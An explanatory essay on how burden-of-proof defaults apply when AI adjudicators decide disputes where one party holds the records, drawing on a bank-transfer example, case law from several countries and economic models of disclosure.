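# Burden-of-Proof Defaults When AI Systems Decide Disputes Between Unequal Parties

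## What does a burden of proof decide, and when does an AI system need one?

In law, the burden of proof determines which side must support a disputed fact with evidence, and which side loses if the evidence leaves the fact in doubt. In most civil cases, the claimant must prove the claim, and the defendant must prove special defences, such as having already paid. Legislatures and courts depart from that pattern in many areas, often because one side holds most of the evidence. The same problem now arises for *AI adjudicators*, which are AI systems that decide disputes or draft decisions for a person to approve. It is most serious when one party is the *record holder*, meaning that it controls the logs, files or data bearing on the disputed fact, as a bank, online platform, employer or government agency often does.

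Suppose a bank customer reports that she did not make a $900 transfer from her account. The bank recorded device, login and location logs for the transfer. She has a phone bill showing that she was on a long call when the money left, and a police report recording her own account of the loss. The bank uses an AI adjudicator for such complaints, and the file it receives contains none of the logs. An employee may have forgotten to attach them, the bank may have deleted them, or nobody may have asked for them.

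The system still has to return an answer. Without the logs, refusing the refund leaves the loss with her, and ordering it moves the loss to the bank. Closing the complaint as "inconclusive" also leaves her without the $900, so for her it has the same effect as a refusal. If the bank had credited her account while it investigated, the same closure would favour her. The system could also choose *deferral*, which means declining to decide until a party supplies named missing facts. This is often sensible, but it only postpones the question, because the bank may reply that it has nothing to send, or may never reply.

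*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a judge has a duty to give judgment and cannot answer *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Legal systems therefore use burden rules, many of them unwritten, to resolve cases with too little evidence. Linna and Linna worry that an AI system could decide such a case without applying those rules correctly, and so unintentionally skip a basic part of procedural justice.

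A *burden-of-proof default* is the rule that fixes who must produce evidence on an issue and who loses the issue if none arrives. A system with no instruction about missing evidence will still resolve cases that lack it in some pattern, which researchers can measure, and that pattern works as a rule for the parties. A tool that only sorts documents doesn't need a default, but a tool whose draft would end the dispute once a person signed it already has one, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

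### The terms, applied to the transfer

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. One is the *burden of production*, the duty to put forward evidence on an issue or lose that issue. If the customer has this burden on the question of who sent the transfer, she loses the issue if she files nothing, but her phone bill and police report might be enough for her claim to continue. If the bank has it, the bank must file something, most obviously the logs, or lose the issue before anyone weighs her papers. This burden can move during a case. Often the claimant must first make an *initial showing* (lawyers say "prima facie case"), the limited evidence she must give before the other side has to answer, and the burden then moves to the other side.

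The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing an issue if the decision-maker remains undecided after all the evidence is in. For example, the bank may send everything, and the logs may show that the transfer was made from her usual phone with the right passcode, but forty miles from her home and office. A thief might have taken her phone for an hour, or she might have made the transfer on a day out and forgotten it. If the adjudicator cannot tell which happened even with all this evidence, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. This burden stays with the same party throughout.

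A separate rule, the *standard of proof*, sets how sure the adjudicator must be before it treats a fact as proved. The ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", often written as above 50%. American law requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, for some civil matters. A bank could sensibly apply a similar standard before recording that a customer had lied, even if it used 50% to decide the refund.

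A *presumption* treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it or, for some presumptions, produces contrary evidence. The bank's policy could create one by stating that a correct passcode means the customer authorised the transfer. The bank would then need only a single log entry, while she would have to show that someone else had her code, which is hard to do with a phone bill. If the policy instead presumed that any transfer she reports within two days was unauthorised, the bank would have to show that she authorised it.

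An *adverse inference* is the conclusion that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt that party. If the bank normally keeps login logs for a year but does not supply the relevant one three weeks after the transfer, the adjudicator might infer that it showed an unfamiliar device. If the bank deletes every such log after a week, the adjudicator can infer very little from its absence. A *default decision* is a ruling against a party because it did not supply the requested evidence, whatever that evidence would have shown.

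Sometimes a party does supply a record, but the record lacks a relevant entry. Suppose the bank sends a login history with no entry from an unknown device. That helps the bank only if the history has *coverage*, meaning it is complete for the question asked, so a missing entry is evidence that the event didn't happen. A list of app logins has no coverage for a transfer someone made by telephone.

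### What a 50% standard leaves open

The standard of proof does not by itself deal with missing evidence. Under that standard, the adjudicator estimates the probability that she is telling the truth and orders a refund if it exceeds 50%. Invented numbers show why this is not enough. Suppose that 40 of every 100 customers who report such a transfer are truthful, and that a phone bill and a police report do not change those odds because a dishonest customer could also obtain them. Suppose too that the logs would show an unfamiliar device in 80% of the truthful cases and 10% of the false ones.

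Without logs, the probability that she is truthful is 40%, so she and the other 99 all lose. With logs, an unfamiliar device raises the probability to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 84%, and a familiar device lowers it to about 13%. Both results are far from 50%. But the bank can read the logs before it decides whether to send them, and it has no reason to send one that would cost it $900 when it can win by sending nothing.

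Keeping the 50% standard but requiring the bank to produce the logs or lose reduces wrong outcomes from 40 to 14. The logs show unfamiliar devices in 32 truthful cases and 6 false ones, so the bank refunds those 38 customers and wins against the other 62, of whom 8 were truthful. The duty can also increase errors. If the bank had no logs for any of the 100 complaints, it would have to pay all 60 false claims, compared with 40 wrong outcomes under the first rule. Economists have modelled when such a duty is worth imposing.

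An adjudicator alert to the bank's incentives could partly solve this problem by adverse inference, treating the bank's silence as a sign of an unfamiliar device. But that is also a rule about missing evidence, and the 50% figure provides neither that rule nor a starting estimate of how likely the customer is to be telling the truth. If the assumed share of truthful customers rises from 40 to 60 in 100, she wins on the same empty file. An assumption about how honest complainants are then decides the case, as a burden of proof would, and in a language model it may be one that nobody chose.

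### What makes the parties unequal

The most obvious inequality between the bank and its customer is that the bank controls the logs. It can also retrieve them more easily. An employee with database access might pull the login history in minutes, while the customer would have to make a formal request, wait, and perhaps pay someone to interpret the result. She may not even know what records exist. A customer who has never heard that banks record device identifiers cannot ask for them, so an adjudicator that waits for her to request the right document may never receive it. The bank also has more experience with disputes. It has seen many such complaints, knows which arguments succeed, and can adjust its record-keeping accordingly, while this may well be the customer's first.

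The record holder can change from issue to issue within one dispute, so the parties' relative size is a poor guide to who should bear the burden of proof. If the question is whether a bank customer gave her passcode to a caller posing as the bank, the call history and text messages are on her phone. In a marketplace refund dispute over an empty box, the buyer has the box, the platform has the tracking data, and the seller, perhaps a very small business, may have only a photograph of the packing table. A subcontractor that kept a daily site diary can be the record holder in a dispute with a developer many times its size. In cases like these, a default that put every burden on the larger party would require records from someone who never had them.

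### Where AI adjudicators operate in late 2026

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a neutral third person, instead of a court, decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers private arbitration, runs a system called the AI Arbitrator, which both sides must opt in to using. The association launched it on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction cases that are decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the association had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association now also offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

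In the American Arbitration Association's AI-led arbitration, each side uploads its argument, evidence and legal authority. The AI summarises them, the parties comment on the summaries, and the AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The Association insists that only the human decides, but under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", so it is an AI adjudicator in the sense used above.

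Those rules don't say which side bears the burden of proof when records are missing. Neither side has to produce a document at the other's request, and the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties chose to submit. If the claimant files no submission and there is no counterclaim, the association closes the case. If the respondent files nothing, the case goes ahead, with no stated consequence for the missing submission. The law governing the contract may well assign the burden, and an experienced arbitrator will often know it. But *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a good arbitrator as one who applies "the relevant rules and law presented", and a party without a lawyer may not know there is a burden rule to present.

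A mistake about the burden would also be hard to catch. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. After the award is issued, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning either, as law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

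The system had issued no awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties have to consent, and there may still be few. The association's February statement to Bloomberg Government that cases could shrink from 60–75 days to 30–45 was therefore a projection. The $2,500 filing cost would rule out a dispute over $900, though the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes eventually. Arbitrators may also use AI without any such framework. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without resolving the accusation.

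In Nevada, a referee employed by the state hears evidence from all sides and decides appeals over unemployment benefits. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that a Google-run tool would soon be used, without claimants' consent, to review the hearing material, check it against state law and draft a ruling for the referee to sign off. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent describes the tool as already in use. The agency's own account, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), says that referees keep complete authority over the outcome and that the tool has cut response times by up to 75%. That figure is unlikely to describe live appeals, because the tool was still weeks from launch in March 2026.

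The tool runs after the hearing, when it is too late to request a personnel file from an employer, so it can only decide how to treat a record that lacks one. In testing, it sometimes failed to gather information from all of an appeal's documents, though the agency's director told The Nevada Independent that this had been fixed. This kind of fault is serious for the parties because evidence the system overlooks has the same effect as evidence nobody filed.

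The contract requires state workers to judge nine in ten of the system's decisions correct. The system could meet that requirement with a default that favors one side, since its errors might fall almost entirely on claimants or almost entirely on employers. The safeguard is the referee's review, which the agency expects to take 10 to 30 minutes, but Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust the draft too much.

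It is harder to tell how bank and card disputes and marketplace refunds are decided, because many begin and end inside the company. A customer who is refused usually cannot tell whether a language model, a fixed refund rule or an employee made the decision. A fraud score or a rule that refunds every order under $20 is simpler software, and its track record does not directly show how well a language model that reads a file will perform. The incentives are easier to see. In arbitration a third body runs the system, but in the $900 case the bank runs the AI adjudicator, holds the logs and would have to pay the refund. If its system treats missing logs as a reason to refuse, the bank saves money whenever it leaves out a log that would have supported the customer.

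## Whom do courts ask for evidence when one side holds the records?

By default, courts require the party making a claim to prove it, and they often do so even when the other side holds the evidence. Human judges, juries and tribunals decided all the cases below. In each, they had to choose which side would lose if a record stayed missing, and an AI adjudicator faces the same choice when a file is incomplete.

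The usual reason for the ordinary rule is that a claimant wants a court to change something, such as moving $900 from a bank to its customer, and should have to justify the change. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) relied on textbook statements of this idea. It noted that American judges apply the rule to claims from job discrimination to securities fraud, usually without comment, and that decisions putting the whole burden on the other side from the start are "extremely rare". The rule also protects people from baseless claims, because without it anyone could make an accusation and leave a stranger with the expense of disproving it.

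### Facts that one party is better placed to know

One old exception applies when a fact is "peculiarly within the knowledge" of the other party. For example, a shopkeeper accused of selling alcohol without a licence can easily show a licence if he has one, while the accuser would have to prove that none exists. Some courts shift only the burden of production to the shopkeeper, and others shift the burden of persuasion as well. Either way, a shopkeeper who offers no evidence loses on that issue.

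The exception is narrower than it sounds. The majority in *Schaffer* repeated an 1832 warning that it is "far from being universal", along with a textbook's observation that people very often have to prove things their opponents know more about. An employee who alleges discrimination, for example, has to prove a manager's motive. If better knowledge alone shifted the burden, the exception would cover a large share of ordinary lawsuits.

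*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", helps people who cannot find out how an accident happened. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a man in the street. The judges thought that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless, and that the injured man should not have to find witnesses inside the building. The doctrine applies when the accident is of a kind that normally involves negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In most American states it lets a jury infer negligence without moving either burden, so a defendant who offers no evidence may or may not lose. In some states it creates a presumption, and a defendant who offers no evidence loses the issue.

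The California Supreme Court took the idea further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient went under anaesthetic for an appendix operation and woke with an injured shoulder. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required those who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. But the doctrine would do little to help the bank customer. A shoulder injury after an appendix operation is strong evidence that somebody made a mistake, whereas customers make genuine transfers every day, so a transfer alone is weak evidence of who sent it.

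### Employers with poor time records

The closest precedent for inadequate company records is a wage case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). A Michigan pottery with about 1,200 workers calculated their hours from time-clock cards, but it rounded each arrival up to the next quarter hour and each departure down to the last one. A worker who clocked in at 6:46 and out at 4:14, with a lunch break between, could lose 56 minutes a day. Seven workers and their union sued for unpaid time, including the walk from the clock to their benches and time spent preparing for work by putting on aprons, greasing their arms and sharpening tools. The official who heard the evidence awarded nothing for that preparation because the workers could not show reliably how long it took. The appeals court agreed that an estimated average was not enough.

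The Supreme Court reversed. Employers had a statutory duty to keep proper records of hours, and dismissing a claim for imprecision would have rewarded them for keeping bad ones. The Court held that when the employer's records are inadequate and the worker has no convincing substitute, the worker must still prove that he did unpaid work and offer enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The burden of production then moves to the employer, who must show the exact amount of work or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If the employer does neither, the court may award pay based on the estimate.

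The workers still lost part of their case. The easier rule applied only to the amount of unpaid work, so they first had to prove in the ordinary way that they had done some. They failed to prove that they had begun productive work before the official start of a shift, or that the company had made them wait around, and the Court allowed no pay for either. Congress largely reversed the ruling on walking and preparation time in 1947, but the rule on burden of proof remained. In 2021 Willett, a federal appeals judge, still described it as the framework for wage claims against employers that fail to keep proper records.

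A duty to keep records does not always have this effect. *Darlegungs- und Beweislast im Überstundenvergütungsprozess* (2022), a press release from Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), concerns a retailer's delivery driver who claimed €5,222.67 for 348 hours of overtime. His time records gave the start and end of each day but no breaks, and he said he had been too busy to take any. A local court ruled for him, relying on a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that employers must have a reliable system for measuring working time. It faulted the retailer for not specifying when the driver had taken breaks.

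The higher courts rejected nearly all of his claim. They reasoned that the EU duty protects workers' health and safety and generally has no bearing on pay, so the burden stayed with him. He had to describe his delivery work in enough detail to show why breaks were impossible, and he had not. A driver out on the road would also know the missing fact at least as well as his employer.

### Lost, destroyed and withheld evidence

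In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who removed it from its socket and refused to give it back. Only the jeweller could produce the stone, so nobody else could value it. According to Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, people in the trade testified to what the finest jewel that would fit the socket would be worth. The Chief Justice told the jury to award that sum unless the jeweller produced the stone and showed that it was of lower quality. The jeweller therefore bore the burden of persuasion on quality, and because he didn't produce the stone, he had to pay the price of the best one possible. Lawyers still cite the case for the maxim that courts presume everything against a *spoliator*, someone who destroys or withholds evidence.

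American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed what they can do when a party loses such records. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, sets out the conditions. The party must have had a duty to preserve the information, which normally arises once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. It must also have failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information must be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the loss or barring that party from offering certain evidence. The judge can instruct a jury that it may draw an adverse inference, or decide the case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the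 other side of the information.

The rule's drafters reasoned that losing evidence through carelessness does not suggest the evidence was unfavourable. As a point about inference this is sound, because a careless office loses helpful and harmful files alike. But the loss still harms someone, and under the intent requirement that is often a party who had no part in it. The requirement also gives record holders less reason to be careful.

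In the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), that requirement blocked an adverse inference about a missing police video. Richard Hoffer sued officers in Yonkers, New York, for excessive force. He testified that an officer tased him twice while he lay face down and incapacitated. The officer testified that he had first fired from about ten feet away, while Hoffer was struggling with two other officers. He also said the taser made a video each time he used it, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log may also have been incomplete, since it listed only one use during the arrest and the officer admitted two. The trial judge suggested that both uses might fall within a single eight-second entry, or that the first had never produced a video.

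The judge refused to tell jurors they could infer that the video was unfavourable to the officers, because the evidence did not establish that any of them had meant to deprive Hoffer of it. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in her closing argument. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the result. It held that a claimant need only show that intent was more likely than not, but that neither negligence nor knowingly losing the record is enough. The court acknowledged that such intent is not easy to prove. The claimant also has to prove it without access to the system that lost the file.

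The outcome depends on the medium and the court. The Second Circuit left its negligence rule in place for non-electronic evidence, so negligently losing a paper notebook could still lead to an adverse inference where losing a video the same way would not. New York's state courts are stricter with record holders. In *Dorman v Luva of NY*, decided in November 2025, an appeals court ordered an adverse inference instruction over lost emails (New York Appellate Digest, 2025). The court found a "culpable state of mind", which in New York can include ordinary negligence, but refused to strike out the defence.

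Missing witnesses raise the same problem as missing files. In the UK Supreme Court case *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), a postman who was born in Nigeria and identifies as black African claimed race discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within Royal Mail. In discrimination cases, British law moves the burden of persuasion to the employer only after the worker shows facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Royal Mail called none of the people who had handled his applications and relied on two managers who knew in general terms how recruitment worked.

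The court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from this. It told tribunals to use common sense and to consider whether an absent witness was available and what that person could have added. Mr Efobi had wanted the tribunal to infer that the recruiters knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. The court held that even those inferences would not have amounted to an initial showing, so Royal Mail never had to explain its decisions. A rule that moves the burden after an initial showing may help a claimant very little if the facts needed for that showing are in the other side's files.

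### A family against a school district

*Schaffer* contains the fullest argument for keeping the ordinary rule when access is unequal. US federal law entitles children with disabilities to an appropriate public education, and school districts must write an individual plan for each child. Brian Schaffer's parents thought he needed smaller classes than his Maryland district's plan offered, so they sent him to a private school and sought compensation for the cost. Congress had not specified who bears the burden of persuasion at the hearing that parents can request. The administrative judge put it on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence exactly balanced and therefore ruled for the parents.

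A federal appeals court then moved the burden back to the parents, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision six to two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that school districts have a "natural advantage" in information and expertise, but found that Congress had dealt with this in other ways. Parents can see every record the school has about their child. If they disagree with the school's evaluation, they can get an independent one at public expense. The district must explain its decision in writing, including the options it rejected, and parents who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

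The majority also worried about cost, since a hearing already cost schools roughly $8,000 to $12,000. It did not want to treat every plan as invalid until the district proved otherwise. It applied the rule equally to both sides, so a district that asks for a hearing to change a plan must prove its case.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that policy, convenience and fairness were all reasons to put the burden of proof on the district. The district has a legal duty to provide the service in dispute, so in her view it should have to show that its plan was adequate. It also knows what it has done for similar children and controls the most persuasive witnesses, the staff working with the child. Most parents, she argued, lack the knowledge and sophistication to challenge a plan effectively. She also thought that districts under budget pressure would favour cheaper options, and that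 bearing the burden of proof would push them toward better plans.

As evidence, Ginsburg noted that the district offered Brian suitable services only after the federal court had put the burden on it. This is a single case, and the offer was for a high school, while the original dispute was about middle schools. Her answer on cost is stronger, because nine states had supported placing the burden on districts and would have been unlikely to do so if they expected it to be very expensive for their schools.

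The majority and Ginsburg disagreed mainly about whether access to records makes up for inexperience in using them. The majority thought the records and an independent expert were enough. A bank customer may have a right to her login history but no expert to interpret it, so the majority's reasoning applies less well to her than to the Schaffers.

Justice Stephen Breyer would have left the choice to the states. Some, including Alaska and Connecticut, already put the burden on the district, while others, such as Indiana, put it on whoever brought the case. He saw no sign that this variation had done harm, and he considered the issue fairly minor because exact ties are rare when both sides bring plenty of evidence. The first *Schaffer* hearing had ten witnesses and more than 50 exhibits. An AI adjudicator that reads a short complaint file will have much less evidence, so its default is likely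 to decide a larger share of cases.

### Who has to prove an exemption

How lawmakers write a rule can also determine who has to prove what. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), members of Cornell's retirement plans sued over the plans' dealings with two financial companies. Federal law prohibits a plan from dealing with companies that provide services to it, but a separate section exempts reasonable arrangements at a reasonable price. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the members must allege that the price was unreasonable or the university must show it was reasonable.

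The Court put the burden on the university. Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation* that the party that wants the benefit of an exemption generally has to plead and prove it. A defendant that doesn't raise the exemption loses it. The Court relied more on the structure of the statute than on who held the fee records. The statute lists more than 20 exemptions, and the Court thought it made no sense for a claimant to disprove them all before knowing which one the defendant would use.

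The drawback is that a plan member can now begin a lawsuit by pointing to a routine purchase. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but warned that suits over innocent conduct would reach discovery, the stage at which the parties must exchange evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* (2025). The Court suggested several ways to stop weak cases before then. Judges can dismiss a suit that identifies no injury, or penalise lawyers who sue when an exemption obviously applies. They can also order the claimant to answer the defence with specific facts. *Have District Courts Answered the Supreme Court's Call for More Pleading Replies* (Tabak, Jordan and Lee, 2026) examines this tool a year after the ruling. The order works much like requiring an initial showing, except that the claimant responds after learning the defence.

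The wording of a bank's refund policy can also suggest who bears the burden of proof. "We refund transfers that the customer did not authorise" suggests that the customer must prove she did not authorise the transfer. "We refund disputed transfers unless the customer authorised them" suggests that authorisation is an exception the bank must prove. An AI adjudicator could treat the two sentences differently even if the person who wrote them saw no difference. Some consumer statutes avoid this problem by stating who must prove authorisation.

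### Judges who assign the burden by access to proof

Spanish law gives judges more freedom. Article 217 of the Civil Procedure Act first divides the burden of proof between claimant and defendant in the usual way, but Article 217(7) then tells judges to consider which side has the evidence or can obtain it more easily. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Principio facilidad probatoria* (2021) explains that this side can bear the consequences of missing proof. Easier access is enough, even if that side has not broken a record-keeping duty or acted in bad faith.

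The rule shifts the burden of persuasion only if an important fact is still in doubt when the judge decides. Cordón Moreno (2024), in *Precisiones sobre la carga de la prueba*, pays particular attention to negative facts that a party cannot prove, or could prove only with great difficulty. "I did not make this transfer" is one example.

Many Latin American lawyers favour *dynamic burdens*, under which the judge assigns the burden of proving a particular fact to the party better placed to prove it. *Aplicabilidad de la teoría de las cargas probatorias dinámicas al proceso civil* (Campos Murillo, 2013) attributes the theory to Argentine scholars and reports that it had gained acceptance in Peru as an exception to the general rule, although no statute there provided for it. *La carga dinámica de la prueba* links the idea to a view of litigation as a joint search for truth, in which both parties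 have a duty to cooperate, especially the more powerful one.

If a judge moves the burden of proof only in the final judgment, the losing party may never have known that it had to produce anything. Article 167 of Colombia's procedural code addresses this by requiring a judge who moves the burden to give the party time to supply the evidence. Article 373 of Brazil's code also requires an opportunity to respond, and it forbids moving the burden to a party that would find it impossible or excessively difficult to meet. An AI adjudicator that moved the burden while drafting its decision would give the record holder no chance to respond.

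Calvinho (2020), in *A favor de la carga de la prueba*, defends the ordinary burden of proof against the theory of dynamic burdens, which supporters have promoted since the 1980s. Nieva-Fenoll (2025) also criticizes dynamic burdens, but considers the burden of proof itself outdated. On this view, the burden made sense when the law fixed how much weight each kind of evidence carried, and lost its purpose once judges could weigh evidence freely. The *Schaffer* hearing is hard to reconcile with that position, because the administrative judge weighed the evidence, found a tie and still needed a rule to decide who won.

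### Another route to the records, and a duty to keep them

A court can also order disclosure, which makes the record holder hand over what it has but leaves the burden of proof where it was. Article 283 bis of the same Act introduced a procedure of this kind in Spain for claims over anti-competitive practices. *Discovery en reclamaciones de daños por prácticas restrictivas de la competencia* (Ferrándiz, 2017) discusses it. Disclosure lets the adjudicator see the records instead of guessing at their contents. It fails if the record holder never made them or has lost them, or if nobody can enforce the order. Moving the burden can still settle the case then, but it means ruling against some honest record holders who have nothing to produce. An adjudicator can also combine the two by ordering the bank to send its logs and ruling against it on the issue if it does not.

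Access to evidence explains much of the difference between the school case and the pottery case. The Schaffers could read the district's whole file and consult an independent expert. The pottery workers could not get accurate records of their hours because the company had none. The American Arbitration Association's AI-led arbitration imposes no duty to produce documents on request, so it lacks the protection that the *Schaffer* majority relied on.

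A duty to keep the records also matters, as does its purpose. The pottery's duty came from the same statute as the workers' right to be paid, whereas the German judges saw the EU duty as a health and safety measure. American federal courts make a similar distinction for electronic records under *Rule 37(e)*, where a separate legal duty to keep a record does not automatically become a duty to preserve it for a lawsuit. But if a company knew of the duty and normally obeyed it, a judge may take one unexplained loss as a sign that the loss was intentional.

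These two considerations do not explain every result. Hoffer had no other way to see the first taser video, if it existed, and he still got no adverse inference. Spanish judges can shift the burden of proof even where nobody had a duty to keep records.

If the bank customer can get a readable login history, free and before the decision, the reasoning in *Schaffer* supports leaving the burden on her. If the bank had to keep that history for her protection and cannot produce it, *Mt. Clemens* gives her some support, but less than it first appears to. The pottery workers and the chimney sweep had each already proved that the other side wronged them, and the missing evidence concerned only how much it owed. The bank customer knows the amount, but without the logs she cannot prove that someone else sent the money.

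## When is it efficient to put the burden on the better-informed party?

Economists give two main reasons for making the better-informed party produce the evidence. That party can often supply it more cheaply, and its silence may be a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Both reasons hold only under certain conditions, which economists set out in their models. The models assume a human judge or arbitrator, but an AI adjudicator that relies on whatever the parties send could use the same arithmetic.

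### Comparing the costs of proof

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to limit spending on evidence. They use the term to mean the burden of production. In their model, the parties disagree about whether some event happened, such as a surgeon's careless mistake. Both sides can obtain the evidence and know what it shows. The evidence is conclusive, and the court sees either all of it or none. Presenting it costs little enough that a party will always do so if that is the only way to win.

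If the patient has the burden, she presents the evidence when it shows carelessness, because she would otherwise lose. When it shows care, she saves the expense of presenting it. The surgeon presents nothing in either case, since he doesn't need favourable evidence and unfavourable evidence would hurt him. If the surgeon has the burden, he presents the evidence only when it shows care, and the patient presents nothing.

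The right side wins under both rules, so they differ only in cost. With the burden on the patient, someone pays for evidence only if the surgeon was careless, and the amount is her cost of proof. With the burden on the surgeon, someone pays only if he was careful, and the amount is his. The court should therefore put the burden on the claimant if

*probability that the event happened × claimant's cost of showing that it did*

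is less than

*probability that it did not happen × defendant's cost of showing that it did not.*

In the $900 dispute, the event is that someone other than the customer made the transfer. Suppose, as before, that 40 of every 100 such complaints are truthful, and that obtaining and explaining the logs would cost the customer $60 and the bank $5. Putting the burden on customers costs an average of 0.4 × $60, or $24 per complaint, while putting it on the bank costs 0.6 × $5, or $3. With 40% of complaints truthful, the bank should have the burden whenever the customer's cost is more than 1.5 times the bank's.

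The rule is more likely to put the burden on claimants when wrongdoing is rare. In Hay and Spier's example, people comply with the law 90% of the time and the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. If the defendant's cost is set at 1, the expected cost of putting the burden on the claimant is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the defendant, so the claimant has the burden.

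The court also knows something about the particular case before it assigns the burden, which Hay and Spier call the signal. The court accounts for the signal using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information. It multiplies the claimant's 0.15 by the chance of seeing the signal if the defendant broke the law, and the defendant's 0.9 by the chance of seeing it if he complied. Since 0.9 is six times 0.15, the claimant keeps the burden unless the signal is at least six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if he complied.

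A surgical instrument left inside a patient is a strong signal of negligence and a typical case for *res ipsa loquitur*, whereas a failed operation is a weak signal because many operations fail even when the surgeon is careful. A defendant who says he has already paid a debt has to prove it, because he can produce a receipt more easily than the creditor can prove that no payment arrived. The complaint alone is a poor signal, according to Hay and Spier. If defendants have the burden, some will pay a small settlement to avoid the cost of proof, which gives people with bad claims a reason to complain.

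The difference in costs remains even when the claimant has a right to demand documents. If she cannot tell which files matter, she may have to search through many of them, and Hay and Spier count that search as part of her cost of proof. They also consider a court that gathers the evidence itself. The court would have to search in every case, while a party with the burden pays only when the evidence is on its side, so the court's search is worthwhile only if it is much cheaper. With the invented costs above, an AI adjudicator with direct access to the bank's database would have to spend less than $3 per complaint to do better than putting the burden on the bank.

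The bank customer does not fit one of the model's assumptions, because she cannot see the logs. If she has no way to get them, the formula still puts the burden on the bank, but the choice is no longer only about cost, because a truthful customer who had the burden would lose.

### How silence can reveal bad news

An adverse inference is strongest when the adjudicator knows that the bank has the logs. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, and economists call it *unraveling*. Suppose firms' records merit scores from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. A firm can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If every firm stayed silent, an outsider would assume the average score of 3, so firms with a 4 or 5 would gain by disclosing. The average among silent firms would then be 2, so firms with a 3 would disclose too. That would lower the average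 to 1.5, and firms with a 2 would also disclose. Only firms with a 1 would have nothing to gain, so the outsider can treat silence as proof of the worst score.

Full disclosure is even easier to reach in a dispute because the two parties are opposed. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that if both sides have all the evidence and can submit it with little effort or expense, every piece helps one side, and that side will submit it. Under those conditions, the burden of production would hardly affect who wins.

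People are worse at this reasoning than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game much like the one above for 45 rounds. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more, because receivers guessed too high when the number wasn't revealed.

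Receivers learned to distrust silence only in the version where players saw the true number after every round. Giving them overall disclosure rates late in the session was not enough. An adjudicator of bank complaints rarely gets such feedback after each case, because it seldom finds out what a missing log contained.

### When the log may not exist

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list naive receivers among the known obstacles to unraveling, along with disclosure costs and uncertainty about whether the sender has any evidence. The last matters most for missing records. Because a bank cannot easily prove that it has no log, a bank that withholds a damaging one can look like a bank that lost its records. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, modelled an arbitrator who cannot verify how much each side knows, and concluded that the unraveling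 argument then "has no force".

Silence may still be informative, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose customers authorised the payment in 100 of 200 complaints, so the adjudicator starts each case with a 50% probability of authorisation. Only an authorised payment leaves a confirming log, and the bank sends that log whenever it still has it. If 90% of confirming logs survive, the bank is silent in 10 of the authorised cases and in all 100 of the others. When the bank is silent, the probability that the payment was authorised is then 10 out of 110, or about 9%. If only 30% survive, the bank is silent in 70 of the authorised cases, and the probability is 70 out of 170, or about 41%.

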